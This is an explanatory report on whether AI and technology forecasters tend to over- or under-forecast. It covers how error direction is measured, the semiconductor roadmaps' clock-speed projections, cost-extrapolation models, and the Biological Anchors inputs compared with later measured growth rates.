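# Which AI Quantities Experts Over-Forecast and Under-Forecast

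## How the direction of a forecast error is measured

AI forecasting means predicting how far artificial intelligence will have come by a given date, precisely enough for someone to check later. Forecasters have predicted test scores, chip speeds, the cost of training a model, the revenue of AI companies and the year in which a machine will first manage some task. Many of the dates have passed, so the size and direction of the errors in these forecasts can now be measured.

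Whether forecasts are too low or too high varies a lot. In 2021, paid forecasters expected the best AI system to score 12.7% on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems, by the middle of 2022, but the best score was 50.3%. Around 2000, chip engineers expected processors faster than 10 GHz (ten billion clock cycles a second) within about a decade, but those processors never came. The kind of quantity may explain the difference, with people expecting too little of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems) and too much of hardware. But the two cases also differ in who made the forecast, the period, the scale of measurement and how the question was chosen, and any of these could be the explanation instead.

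### Signed errors and outcome percentiles

Forecasters over-forecast when they expect more progress than occurred, or expect it earlier, and under-forecast when they expect less progress, or expect it later. A lower cost means more progress, so someone who predicts a cost below the actual one has over-forecast. The terms "optimist" and "pessimist" would be misleading here because many people who expect fast AI progress dread it.

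The signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, so for MATH it was −37.6 percentage points. The average signed error shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low, but it is a poor measure of accuracy because misses in opposite directions cancel. Someone who is 30 points too high on half the questions and 30 points too low on the rest has an average signed error of zero, even though every forecast is 30 points off. Forecasts are systematically biased when their signed errors tend in one direction across many questions by more than chance would explain.

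Signed errors in different units, such as 1 GHz and 15 percentage points, cannot be averaged. The outcome percentile avoids this problem, but it requires a forecast in the form of a probability distribution. It equals 100 × F(x), where x is the value that occurred and F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to values below x. Over many questions, an unbiased forecaster averages 50. A higher average means under-forecasting and a lower one means over-forecasting; for costs, the analyst first subtracts the percentile from 100. *AI forecasting two years in*, one forecaster's review of his own record, puts one benchmark result at the 41st percentile of his forecast and another at the 66th. He had expected slightly too much of the first and somewhat too little of the second, but neither result should have surprised him.

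Here are five invented forecasts.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on a coding test | 40% | 55% | 80 |
| Best score on a science test | 30% | 50% | 90 |
| Speed of the fastest new chip | 6 GHz | 5 GHz | 25 |
| Papers published in a subfield | 1,000 | 850 | 20 |
| Driverless share of a city's taxi trips | 12% | 10% | 35 |

This forecaster under-forecasts benchmarks and over-forecasts everything else. The percentiles for the two test scores average 85, and those for the other three questions average about 27. These errors cancel when all five percentiles are pooled, so the overall average is exactly 50 and shows no bias.

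How seriously to take such a split depends on how likely it is to arise by chance. An unbiased forecaster's average percentile would be 85 or more on two independent questions about 4.5% of the time, and 27 or less on three questions about 9% of the time. Both happening together is unlikely, but that calculation holds only if someone chose the categories before seeing the outcomes. Grouping the two highest of any five percentiles together will always give that group a higher average than the rest. Real questions are also rarely independent. One strong new model can raise the scores on every benchmark in a set within a month, and ten under-forecasts with a common cause are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

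Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, ran this kind of check on 69 resolved questions. The pooled questions showed no evidence of bias, while separate categories leaned in different directions, as in the invented table. Prieto tested the pooled questions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is stricter than checking the average. It compares the whole spread of outcome percentiles with the even spread that an unbiased and well-calibrated forecaster would produce, with as many outcomes between 0 and 10 as between 40 and 50. An average alone would miss the errors of a forecaster whose outcomes alternate between the 1st and 99th percentiles, because those percentiles also average 50.

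### Linear, logarithmic and log-odds scales

Changing the scale does not change the outcome percentile or the sign of any single error, because a forecast that is too low in dollars is also too low in the logarithm of dollars. It does change the size of errors, and so their average. Suppose two companies each have a forecast revenue of $20 billion, and one earns $40 billion and the other $10 billion. On a linear scale, the signed errors are −20 and +10, and their average, −5, indicates under-forecasting. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal multiples, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of two in opposite directions, so the errors cancel. The logarithmic scale is usually more sensible for quantities that grow by multiples, such as revenue or computing power.

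Test scores need a different scale because they cannot pass 100%. The usual choice is log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the score as a fraction. A rise from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by about 2.04. The same multiple raises a score of 10% to about 18.5% and a score of 50% to about 67%. These three rises are equal on the log-odds scale, and benchmark scores often rise more steadily on that scale than in percentage points.

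The table below shows an invented benchmark whose score moves by that step every year. The last column gives the forecasts of someone who, each year, adds the latest gain in percentage points to the current score.

| Year | Actual score | Forecast: last year's gain repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | |
| 1 | 4.0% | |
| 2 | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 11.7% |
| 4 | 26.2% | 21.8% |
| 5 | 42.0% | 37.6% |
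| 6 | 59.6% | 57.8% |
| 7 | 75.1% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 86.0% | 90.6% |

A forecaster who saw the first two scores and added two points a year would expect 14% in year 6 and be more than 45 points too low. The forecaster in the table does much better by updating every year, but still under-forecasts for five years in a row and then over-forecasts. The error changes direction only because the position on the curve changes, since the forecaster and the kind of quantity stay the same. So if most of the benchmark questions in a collection start from low scores, under-forecasting may reflect straight-line thinking and have little to do with benchmarks themselves.

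Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* quotes respondents who tried to use the curve, arguing that scores climb fast once they reach the "steep part of the s-curve". Log-odds is only an approximation, because faulty questions can hold the best attainable score below 100%, and guessing alone earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options.

### Levels, dates and probabilities

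On a level question, forecasters predict a value on a fixed date, such as the best score on a test on 31 December 2025, while on a date question they predict when a fixed value will be reached. Both can be answered from the same curve of future progress, but the errors are in different units and do not convert at a fixed rate. If a forecaster has the invented benchmark exactly right except that everything comes a year late, the delay produces an error of 2 percentage points in year 1 and nearly 18 in year 6. A large miss on a level question can therefore be a small miss in time if progress was fast when the question closed.

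The direction of error is also harder to measure for questions about dates, because some errors show up sooner than others. If someone predicted in 2022 that a milestone would arrive in 2035, that forecast can be proved wrong by the end of 2026 only if the milestone has already arrived, which would make it an under-forecast of progress. An over-forecast would not show until after 2035. A list of milestones that AI has already reached will therefore contain too many under-forecasts, however good the forecasters were, and a list of predicted dates that have passed without the event will contain too many over-forecasts. To avoid both biases, an evaluator can take every question in the original set, add up the probabilities that the forecasts gave to each event happening by today, and compare the total with the number of events that did happen.

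That turns a date question into a probability question, which many surveys ask from the start, such as how likely an event is to happen by 2030. A single answer shows very little about bias, because a person who gave an event 10% may have been reasonable even though it happened. If ten unrelated events each got 10% and four happened, the case for under-forecasting is much stronger.

### Forecasts, targets and sales claims

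All of this assumes that the number is a forecast, meaning what the speaker thought would happen. That can be hard to establish, as the 10 GHz processor shows. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), a planning document to which 839 experts from five world regions contributed, lists a clock speed of 11.5 GHz for 2010. Its foreword says the document "predicts the main trends", but its introduction says the numbers were put together "in the spirit of a challenge", to show what the industry would have to achieve to stay on its historical path. The coordinating committee set high-level targets partly as an incentive, to offset the technical working groups' tendency to grow cautious. Red cells marked values that nobody yet knew how to manufacture, and for some of these the consensus was that the industry would never reach them. The ITRS warns that it would be "a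 serious mistake" to read every number as a sure thing.

The roadmap's interim tables were even further from a central estimate. The 2000 update, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, used values that its committee called the "most optimistic of three scenarios".

Planners set targets to motivate people and may be content to miss them fairly often, so scoring targets as forecasts will tend to produce over-forecasts. Expectations for clock speed, though, did not rest on targets alone. An engineering text of the period, *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, states flatly that processors would be running beyond 10 GHz by 2010, so at least some specialists believed it.

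Sales claims are harder to handle because they come from people who gain when others believe them, such as a company head who is raising money, and who may or may not be sincere. They are also easily mistaken for forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) says that leaders of AI companies forecast a surge in economic growth by the 2030s. In support, it quotes a 2024 remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about growth of 20% a year in the developing world. Amodei had called this a dream scenario and "perhaps a goal to aim for", so growth below 20% would be weak evidence that he over-forecast anything.

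### Five groups of forecasts

Five collections of forecasts come up repeatedly in the evidence on AI. In each, people answered set questions under known rules, which removes most of the doubt about whether their answers were forecasts rather than targets or sales talk. The collections differ in who answered and in the form of the answers.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, to run a contest on benchmark scores. The contest was open from August to the end of September 2021. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025 on four benchmarks, two of text and two of images or video. Hypermind's interface limited how wide some of the distributions could be. A distribution narrower than the forecaster's real uncertainty pushes outcome percentiles towards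 0 or 100.

The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament began in 2019, when the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned its questions. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, opened the contest to anyone in December 2020, with $50,000 in prizes and three rounds running to April 2021. According to Prieto, the tournament had 111 questions on benchmarks, computing power, numbers of papers and economic indicators, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto scored the site's combined forecast on each question at the time the question closed. Entrants had to answer every question in a round to win a prize in it, so they could not answer only on topics they liked.

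The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitics and economics. They made and discussed forecasts in four stages and were rewarded for both accuracy and persuasive reasoning. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the 172 questions covered climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Participants forecast both levels (benchmark scores) and a date (the year in which an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students).

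The AI Digest 2025 survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 people, mostly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior: 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the respondents were not representative of the field. The questions covered five benchmarks, four of OpenAI's risk ratings, company revenue and public concern, all for the end of 2025, and respondents could skip any of them. Each question came with background figures, some of them out of date. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) notes that the survey gave 35% as the best existing score on a cybersecurity test when a government institute had already measured 45%. An outdated baseline like this can lower forecasts regardless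 of how fast respondents expect progress to be.

LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is also run by the Forecasting Research Institute and has held surveys roughly monthly since June 2025. Murphy and colleagues report 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Participants receive a fee for each survey and can win prizes for accuracy. For most quantities they give a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. These show only which of four bands an outcome fell in, and an unbiased, well-calibrated forecaster would have a quarter of outcomes in each. For other questions they give a probability or a single number, and headline results can confuse the two. A critic commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the report gave probabilities for three broad scenarios of AI progress when the panel had never been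 asked for any. The critic pointed out that a predicted vote share of 55% is not a 55% chance of winning. The institute then reworded its report.

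## Chip roadmaps and processor clock speed

The 10 GHz processor was one forecast in an unusually long series. From 1992 to 2015, chip engineers published roadmaps that forecast transistor sizes, voltages, costs and clock speeds for specific years, up to 15 years ahead. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, started the series. In 1998 it invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the national roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Full editions came out in odd years and smaller updates in even years.

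The roadmap existed to coordinate suppliers. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials, packages and design software at about the same time, and no single company makes them all. In 2001, twelve working groups each wrote a chapter on one speciality, and a central committee set summary tables to keep them consistent. According to ITRS, just over half of that year's contributors worked for chip makers, and most of the others came from equipment suppliers, research institutes and universities. These people knew the technology and their companies' plans far better than outsiders, so ignorance of the field cannot explain their errors.

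### Projected and actual clock speeds

Each clock cycle is one step of a processor's work. The table shows the clock speeds, in gigahertz, that successive editions of the roadmap projected for the fastest circuits on a high-performance chip. The 1999 figures come from *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, which reprinted them a year later. The others come from the 2001 edition, ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) and ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007).

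| Edition | 2001 | 2005 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 | 2020 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.5 | ≈5.0 | ≈8.4 | ≈12.2 | – | – | 17% |
| 2001 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 19.3 | 28.8 | – | 21% |
| 2005 | – | 5.2 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 23.0 | 39.7 | 73.1 | 19% |
| 2007 | – | – | 4.7 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 12.4 | 8% |
| 2011 and 2013 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | about 4% |
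| Fast processors on sale | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2% from 2005 |

The ≈ sign marks a value interpolated between the years the edition lists. The last row uses Intel's Pentium 4 for 2001 and 2005 and IBM's server and mainframe chips after that. Most desktop processors were slower than IBM's chips, so the later projections would look worse if compared with desktop processors.

The 1999 edition's early clock speed forecasts were slightly too low. It listed 2.1 GHz for 2002, but Design & Reuse (2001), a trade news site, reported that chip makers were already reaching that speed in 2001. The edition's figure for 2005 was also a little below the Pentium 4's 3.8 GHz. The figures for later years in the same row were much too high. Someone who scored the edition in 2005 would have concluded that chip engineers were too cautious about clock speed.

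The next two editions raised the projections just as real progress was ending. The projection for 2014 was 13.5 GHz in the 1999 edition and 28.4 GHz in the 2005 edition. The 2005 edition's projection for 2020 was 14 times too high. According to the introduction to the 2013 edition, projections more than five years ahead had repeatedly needed cutting, but those for clock speed were raised twice before they were cut.

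None of the rows above averages near 41% growth a year, although people sometimes summarise this record as a fall in assumed growth from 41% to 4%. The 41% figure is the pace of the 1990s, when clock speed doubled every two years. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a set of lecture slides by the chair of the 2001 design group, explains that the group had concluded this pace could not last. Its model had clock speed doubling about every three years until 2010 and every five years after that. Extending the 41% trend from 2 GHz in 2001 would have given about 45 GHz in 2010, nearly nine times the actual figure. The 2001 edition's forecast was much closer, but still too high by a factor of 2.2.

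### Why clock speeds stalled

According to Kahng, clock speed doubled with each generation of chips for two roughly equal reasons. Smaller transistors switched about 1.4 times faster, and designers split the processor's work into shorter steps, which raised clock speed by another factor of 1.4. Designers could not keep shortening the steps, because a clock pulse cannot be shorter than six to eight times the delay of an inverter, the simplest logic gate. Kahng put the practical limit for a whole step at 14 to 16 delays. The 2001 edition allowed for this limit and so projected slower growth, but it still assumed that clock speed would rise with transistor speed.

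That assumption came from Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard, an IBM engineer who described it with colleagues in 1974. Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage in the same proportion. The transistor then switches in about 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1.4 times faster. The power it uses for switching is roughly

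P = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (the charge it must move for each volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Capacitance falls to 0.7, the square of the voltage falls to 0.49 and clock speed rises to 1.43, so power falls to about 0.49. The transistor also takes up 0.49 of its former area. Twice as many transistors therefore fit on the chip, each running 1.4 times faster, and the chip gives off no more heat than before.

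The industry did not follow this recipe. Allan, Edenfeld, Joyner and colleagues (2002), in *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, report that voltage had been falling only to 0.85 of its former level in each generation, while clock speed doubled. Putting those numbers into the formula gives 0.7 × 0.85² × 2, or about 1. Each transistor used as much power as its predecessor in half the area, so heat per square centimetre doubled with every generation.

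Lowering the voltage faster would have helped, but leakage made that difficult. A transistor is a switch that turns on when its input passes a threshold voltage. If the supply voltage falls, the threshold has to fall too, or the switch becomes slow. But as the threshold falls, the current that leaks through a switch that is off grows exponentially. In the 2001 plans shown in Kahng's slides, this leakage rises a thousandfold by 2016 in high-performance chips. Current also began to leak through the insulating layer inside each transistor, which by then was less than two nanometres thick.

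Leakage also raised the power needed to get extra speed out of an existing design. In slides for chip designers, Naffziger (2006) showed that chips whose top speeds differed by a factor of 1.25 could differ more than threefold in leakage. Raising the voltage to reach a speed target did not solve the problem, because power grows with the square of the voltage.

All this heat has to leave the chip through its package. The 2001 edition allowed for a maximum of 130 watts in 2001, 218 in 2010 and 288 in 2016. This assumed that customers would accept ever hotter chips, but they did not. The ITRS's successor, the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) from the engineering association IEEE, reports that processors reached a limit of 120 to 130 watts in the mid-2000s. Staying below that limit without expensive cooling kept clock speeds under about 5 to 6 GHz.

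Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. By the formula, a core running at 0.8 of its former speed and voltage uses 0.51 of its former power. Two such cores use about as much power as the original one and can do 1.6 times the work, if programmers can divide the work between them. Many tasks have parts that must run in sequence, so performance on general computing no longer doubled every two years, as IEEE notes. Graphics processors, which run thousands of simple calculations side by side, restored the old pace for tasks that divide well, such as neural networks.

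### A known limit missing from the model

The physics was already known. Dennard warned in a 1974 paper that leakage does not shrink with the rest of the transistor. According to a standard 1995 textbook, power was becoming the dominant concern in chip design, and no new technology seemed ready to relieve it. In 2002 Kahng told students that designers were running out of ways to gain speed by using more power. That same year, Allan and colleagues warned that by 2016 processors built with existing techniques would draw more than 25 times the power their packages allowed. They also expected designers to respond by putting several cores on each chip.

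The clock speed figure came from a formula that left this knowledge out, so in effect it showed how fast a chip could run if heat did not matter. The 2005 edition defined it as the speed at which one step would last 12 inverter delays. At 5.2 GHz, a step lasts 192 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), or 12 delays of 16 picoseconds each. The transistor working group expected transistors to become about 17% faster every year, and the projected clock speed rose with them.

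The 2007 edition of the roadmap was the first to include maximum power in its list of reasons why clock speed could not keep rising as before, although processors had by then been limited by power for some years. A note in that edition explains that the transistor group kept its 17% figure, but the design group cut clock growth to about 8% to reflect the recent slowdown and to keep chips below 200 watts. The revised projection was still too high, though by 2010 it was only 13% above the speed of IBM's fastest chip.

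The earlier editions' numbers can be defended as partly targets, and Kahng listed "requirement" against "prediction" among the standing tensions in the roadmap. This defence is somewhat convincing for the 2016 or 2020 figures, but less so for near-term ones. The notes to the 2001 tables call their dates "current best estimates" of when each technology would arrive, and the 2005 edition gives 5.2 GHz for 2005 itself, when the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz. A figure for the current year can hardly have been a long-range target, but it may have been a theoretical maximum that nobody checked against the chips on sale.

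A researcher later asked several industry insiders whether the 2007 revisions showed a failure to predict or only the end of some ambitious targets. Only Dennard responded to that question, writing, "I cannot comment on wishful thinking vs hard facts", and adding, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." Moore's law is Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals.

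Dennard's remark suggests that experts who knew about the obstacle might still have projected growth because they had seen many other obstacles disappear. The 1999 edition warned of a "Red Brick Wall", a set of requirements with no known solution, that could stop further shrinking by 2005. The 2001 edition moved that date up to 2003. Shrinking continued anyway, because engineers found new materials for the insulating layer and new shapes for the transistor. IEEE dates the plans for these changes to 1998 and their arrival in factories to 2003 through 2011. Assuming that someone would find a solution had therefore served the industry well, but it failed for clock speed, where the practical solution was to stop raising it.

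### Transistor density and computing per dollar

The same editions were much more accurate about the size of chip features. The usual measure is the half-pitch, half the distance from one metal line to the next in the densest layer of wiring. The 2005 edition projected a half-pitch of 18 nanometres for 2018 and 14 for 2020. According to IEEE, the most advanced logic chips of 2020 had a half-pitch of 18 nanometres (manufacturers sold them as "5 nm", a label that matches no feature on the chip). The projection was therefore about two years early over a span of 15 years.

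Half-pitch is a distance, so density depends on its square. On that basis, chips in 2020 had about 60% of the density that the 2005 edition implied and 7% of the clock speed it projected. The same experts made both over-forecasts, but the density error would have done little harm to anyone's plans.

The amount of computation a dollar buys matters most for AI. Ajeya Cotra forecast this quantity in 2020 to estimate when developers could afford to train very capable systems, and some questions in the Metaculus tournament also concerned computing power. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) measured it for 470 models of graphics processor released between 2006 and 2021, dividing each chip's peak number of operations per second by its price. The result doubled about every two and a half years, or grew by roughly 32% a year. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of about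 30% a year for chips used in machine learning. Clock speeds in the table hardly changed between 2006 and 2021.

Computing per dollar could keep growing because engineers can raise it in several ways, including faster clocks, denser circuits, more cores, simpler arithmetic and cheaper manufacturing. When one of these stops working, they can put more effort into the others, but they have no similar range of alternatives for raising clock speed. Someone who predicted in 2001 that faster clocks would keep making computing cheaper would have been right that it would get cheaper, but badly wrong about how.

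### How far past trends can predict costs

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well simple extrapolation works for aggregate quantities like these. They used historical costs for 53 technologies, including computer hardware, energy technologies and many chemicals. They started with 66 but excluded those whose costs showed no clear improvement, which favours extrapolation because a forecaster does not know in advance which technologies will improve.

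Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of cost in a given year, then

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + noise

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, and the noise has a standard deviation of K. For a technology that is getting cheaper, μ is negative. A random shock in one year moves the starting point for all later years, so costs do not return to an old trend line after a bad year.

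A forecaster who wants to look τ years ahead estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and multiplies the estimate by τ. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks accumulate, which adds K²τ to the variance of the error. The estimate of μ is also slightly off, and that mistake repeats every year, which adds K²τ²/m. Together they give

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast based on five yearly changes, the standard deviation of the error is about 1.1K after one year, 3.2K after five, 5.5K after ten and 10K after twenty, where K is the typical yearly deviation from the trend. If costs typically deviate by 10% in a year, a typical error is a factor of about 1.7 after ten years and 2.7 after twenty. Over long horizons, most of the error comes from uncertainty about the true rate of improvement, which more years of data reduce.

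To check the formula, Farmer and Lafond made hindcasts, which are forecasts of past years using only earlier data. For each year in each technology's record, they estimated the drift from the preceding few years and compared the resulting predictions with the costs that followed. They divided each error by the technology's own noise so that they could pool stable and erratic technologies. The pooled errors grew with the horizon much as the model predicted. They were somewhat larger than a pure random walk implies, but the fit became close once the model allowed part of one year's shock to carry over into the next.

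This result gives forecasters a sensible range of error for costs, and it gives no reason to expect extrapolations to be mostly too high or mostly too low. But it assumes that the average rate of improvement stays about the same, and for clock speed it did not. If clock speed had also strayed from its trend by 10% a year, the formula would put the typical 15-year error at a factor of about 2.2. The 2005 edition missed by a factor of 14, which is more than three standard deviations away on the logarithmic scale. Random variation around a steady trend would almost never produce a miss that large. Forecasters could not have told from clock speeds recorded before 2003 that the trend was about to end, but there was a warning in the power figures.

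## Spending, chip prices and algorithms in the Biological Anchors forecast

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast combined the falling price of computation, growth in what developers spend on training, and improvement in their algorithms. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the results as roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. It is too early to score that median, but the growth rates behind it can be compared with later measurements.

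### How the model produces a date

Cotra began by estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with 2020 algorithms. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, took about 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. Nobody knew how much more a transformative system would need, so she made six guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. One anchor is the number of operations performed by all animal brains over evolutionary history. Others assume a system that computes about as much as a human brain, and differ in how far ahead it must learn to plan, from seconds to years. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low.

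She then forecast how much computation developers would be able to afford, adjusted for better algorithms. This adjusted quantity is called effective compute:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

If new algorithms reach the same capability with half the FLOP, the algorithmic gain is 2. Effective compute is the product of the three terms, so its yearly growth factor is the product of theirs. If effective compute grows g-fold a year and the requirement is G times what developers can already afford, they will be able to afford it in log G / log g years.

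Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) puts the gap at twelve orders of magnitude. At about 2.4-fold growth a year, closing it takes 32 years from 2020, so the forecast date is 2052, close to Cotra's median. Her full model uses a probability distribution for the requirement and lets growth rates change over time, but the short formula shows how strongly the date depends on the growth rate g.

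### Forecast and measured growth rates

Alexander compares Cotra's yearly multipliers with Epoch AI's measurements, which he takes from Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). The last column below shows each input's share of the total shortfall, calculated on a logarithmic scale.

| Input | Cotra | Measured | Share of shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4 | 1.7 | 13% |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.4 | 5% |
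| Length of training runs | – | 1.5 | 27% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 | 55% |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 10.7 | |

Cotra's three factors multiply to about 2.4, not the 3.6 that Alexander's text gives as her total. The 3.6 is Epoch's figure for growth in physical computation, before any gain from algorithms. Cotra's factors agree with the doubling times that Hadshar reports from the original model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years (1.32-fold a year), spending doubles every two years from 2025 to 2040 (1.41-fold), and better algorithms halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor (1.22- to 1.41-fold).

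At Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold a year, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient over five years. At 3.0-fold a year, they become 243 times as efficient over the same period, a gain that would take 21 years at Cotra's rate.

Training length has no entry of its own partly because Cotra's spending input was the whole computing cost of the most expensive training run, which rises with the length of the run. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.5 gives 2.55, close to the 2.5-fold yearly growth in training costs that Crox uses. By Cotra's definition, spending grew about 2.5-fold a year, while she expected 1.4-fold. Alexander's verdict that she was "pretty close" on spending holds only if training length is counted separately.

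The 1.4 was also her rate for the years after 2025. Until then she expected spending on the largest run to grow much faster, from about $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025. A commenter on Crox's post cites an Epoch estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If that was near the maximum for the year, Cotra over-forecast the level of spending in 2025 while under-forecasting its later growth. The comparison is uncertain because she thought the most expensive run would probably be unreleased.

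A forecast of companies' total computing bills would have needed far larger numbers. The same commenter puts OpenAI's total for 2024 at $7 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Most of this money does not go into any single training run.

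### The XPT forecasts of the same inputs

In 2022, 31 or 32 superforecasters in the XPT answered each of three questions that overlap with Cotra's inputs. They forecast the lowest price of a GFLOPS (a billion operations per second) on a widely used processor, the computing cost of the largest AI experiment, and the improvement in training efficiency on an image-classification task. Hadshar converts their median answers into the terms of Cotra's model.

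| Input | XPT superforecasters | Cotra | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (revised in 2022) | above both by 2023 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million in 2024 | $1 billion in 2025 | about $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Years for that cost to double | 8.4 | 2.5 | about 0.8 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the computation required | 1.6 | 2 to 3.5 | about 0.6 to 0.8 |

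The superforecasters made their largest error on spending. According to Epoch's estimates, costs had passed their 2024 figure by 2023. A cost of $35 million, doubling every 8.4 years, would reach only about $300 million in 2050, and GPT-4.5 exceeded that 25 years early. Many of the superforecasters had estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra had worked backwards from what a company might pay for a transformative system. The superforecasters also had two more years of evidence than Cotra and a nearer date to forecast.

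The gap on chip prices arises partly because the XPT asked for retail prices, while Cotra assumed that large buyers pay two to three times less. But some superforecasters also used outdated data and predicted future prices above those already on offer. Cotra, too, had originally underestimated how much computation a dollar buys. When she raised her estimate in 2022, she cited a new chip that was two to three times more powerful, the discounts for large buyers, and better use of each chip's capacity. Cotra and the superforecasters therefore both under-forecast hardware progress in this case, although chip engineers had earlier over-forecast clock speeds.

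The superforecasters expected faster progress than Cotra only in algorithms, where their forecast was closer to the measured rate. However, their question was about a narrow task, while Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress on a broad one. With all the XPT medians as inputs, her model gives a median date of about 2090, and the probability that enough computation is affordable by 2050 falls from about 46% to about 20%. Slow growth in spending delays the date more than any other input.

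### Why the algorithm figure was too low

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who studied six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019. They trained each one until it matched the performance of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, and counted the FLOP required. The 2019 classifier needed about 1/44 as many as AlexNet, so the computation required halved roughly every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

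She then lowered this rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow test with a clear score, but could not do so on a transformative system that did not yet exist. Building such a system might also require separate advances in areas such as vision and language. She acknowledged that the adjustment was rough, writing that of the model's four main components, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". The adjustment accounts for about three tenths of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0 on a logarithmic scale. The rest is the gap between the 1.7-fold figure she started with and 3.0.

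Matching AlexNet is a poor guide to progress on the most advanced systems because it takes little computation, and some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and about 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷ FLOP. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 gives an advantage of about 91 times.

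This also makes it harder to treat algorithms and spending as separate inputs. If an algorithm gives most of its benefit only in large training runs, some of the measured efficiency gain would not have occurred without more spending. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the size of this effect depends on how algorithmic progress is measured.

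### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

The threefold estimate comes from data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses results from many benchmarks to place models of different ages on one capability scale. From this it estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which compounds to nearly 7,800-fold in five years.

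*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a still higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how much less compute later models need to match an earlier model's capability, and it includes gains made after pre-training. A commenter objected that a few inefficient models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Later developers could easily improve on these models' efficiency, which is little evidence of progress among the most efficient models. The objection weakens the 60-fold figure as a measure of frontier progress, but it doesn't support the Biological Anchors figure of 1.3-fold a year.

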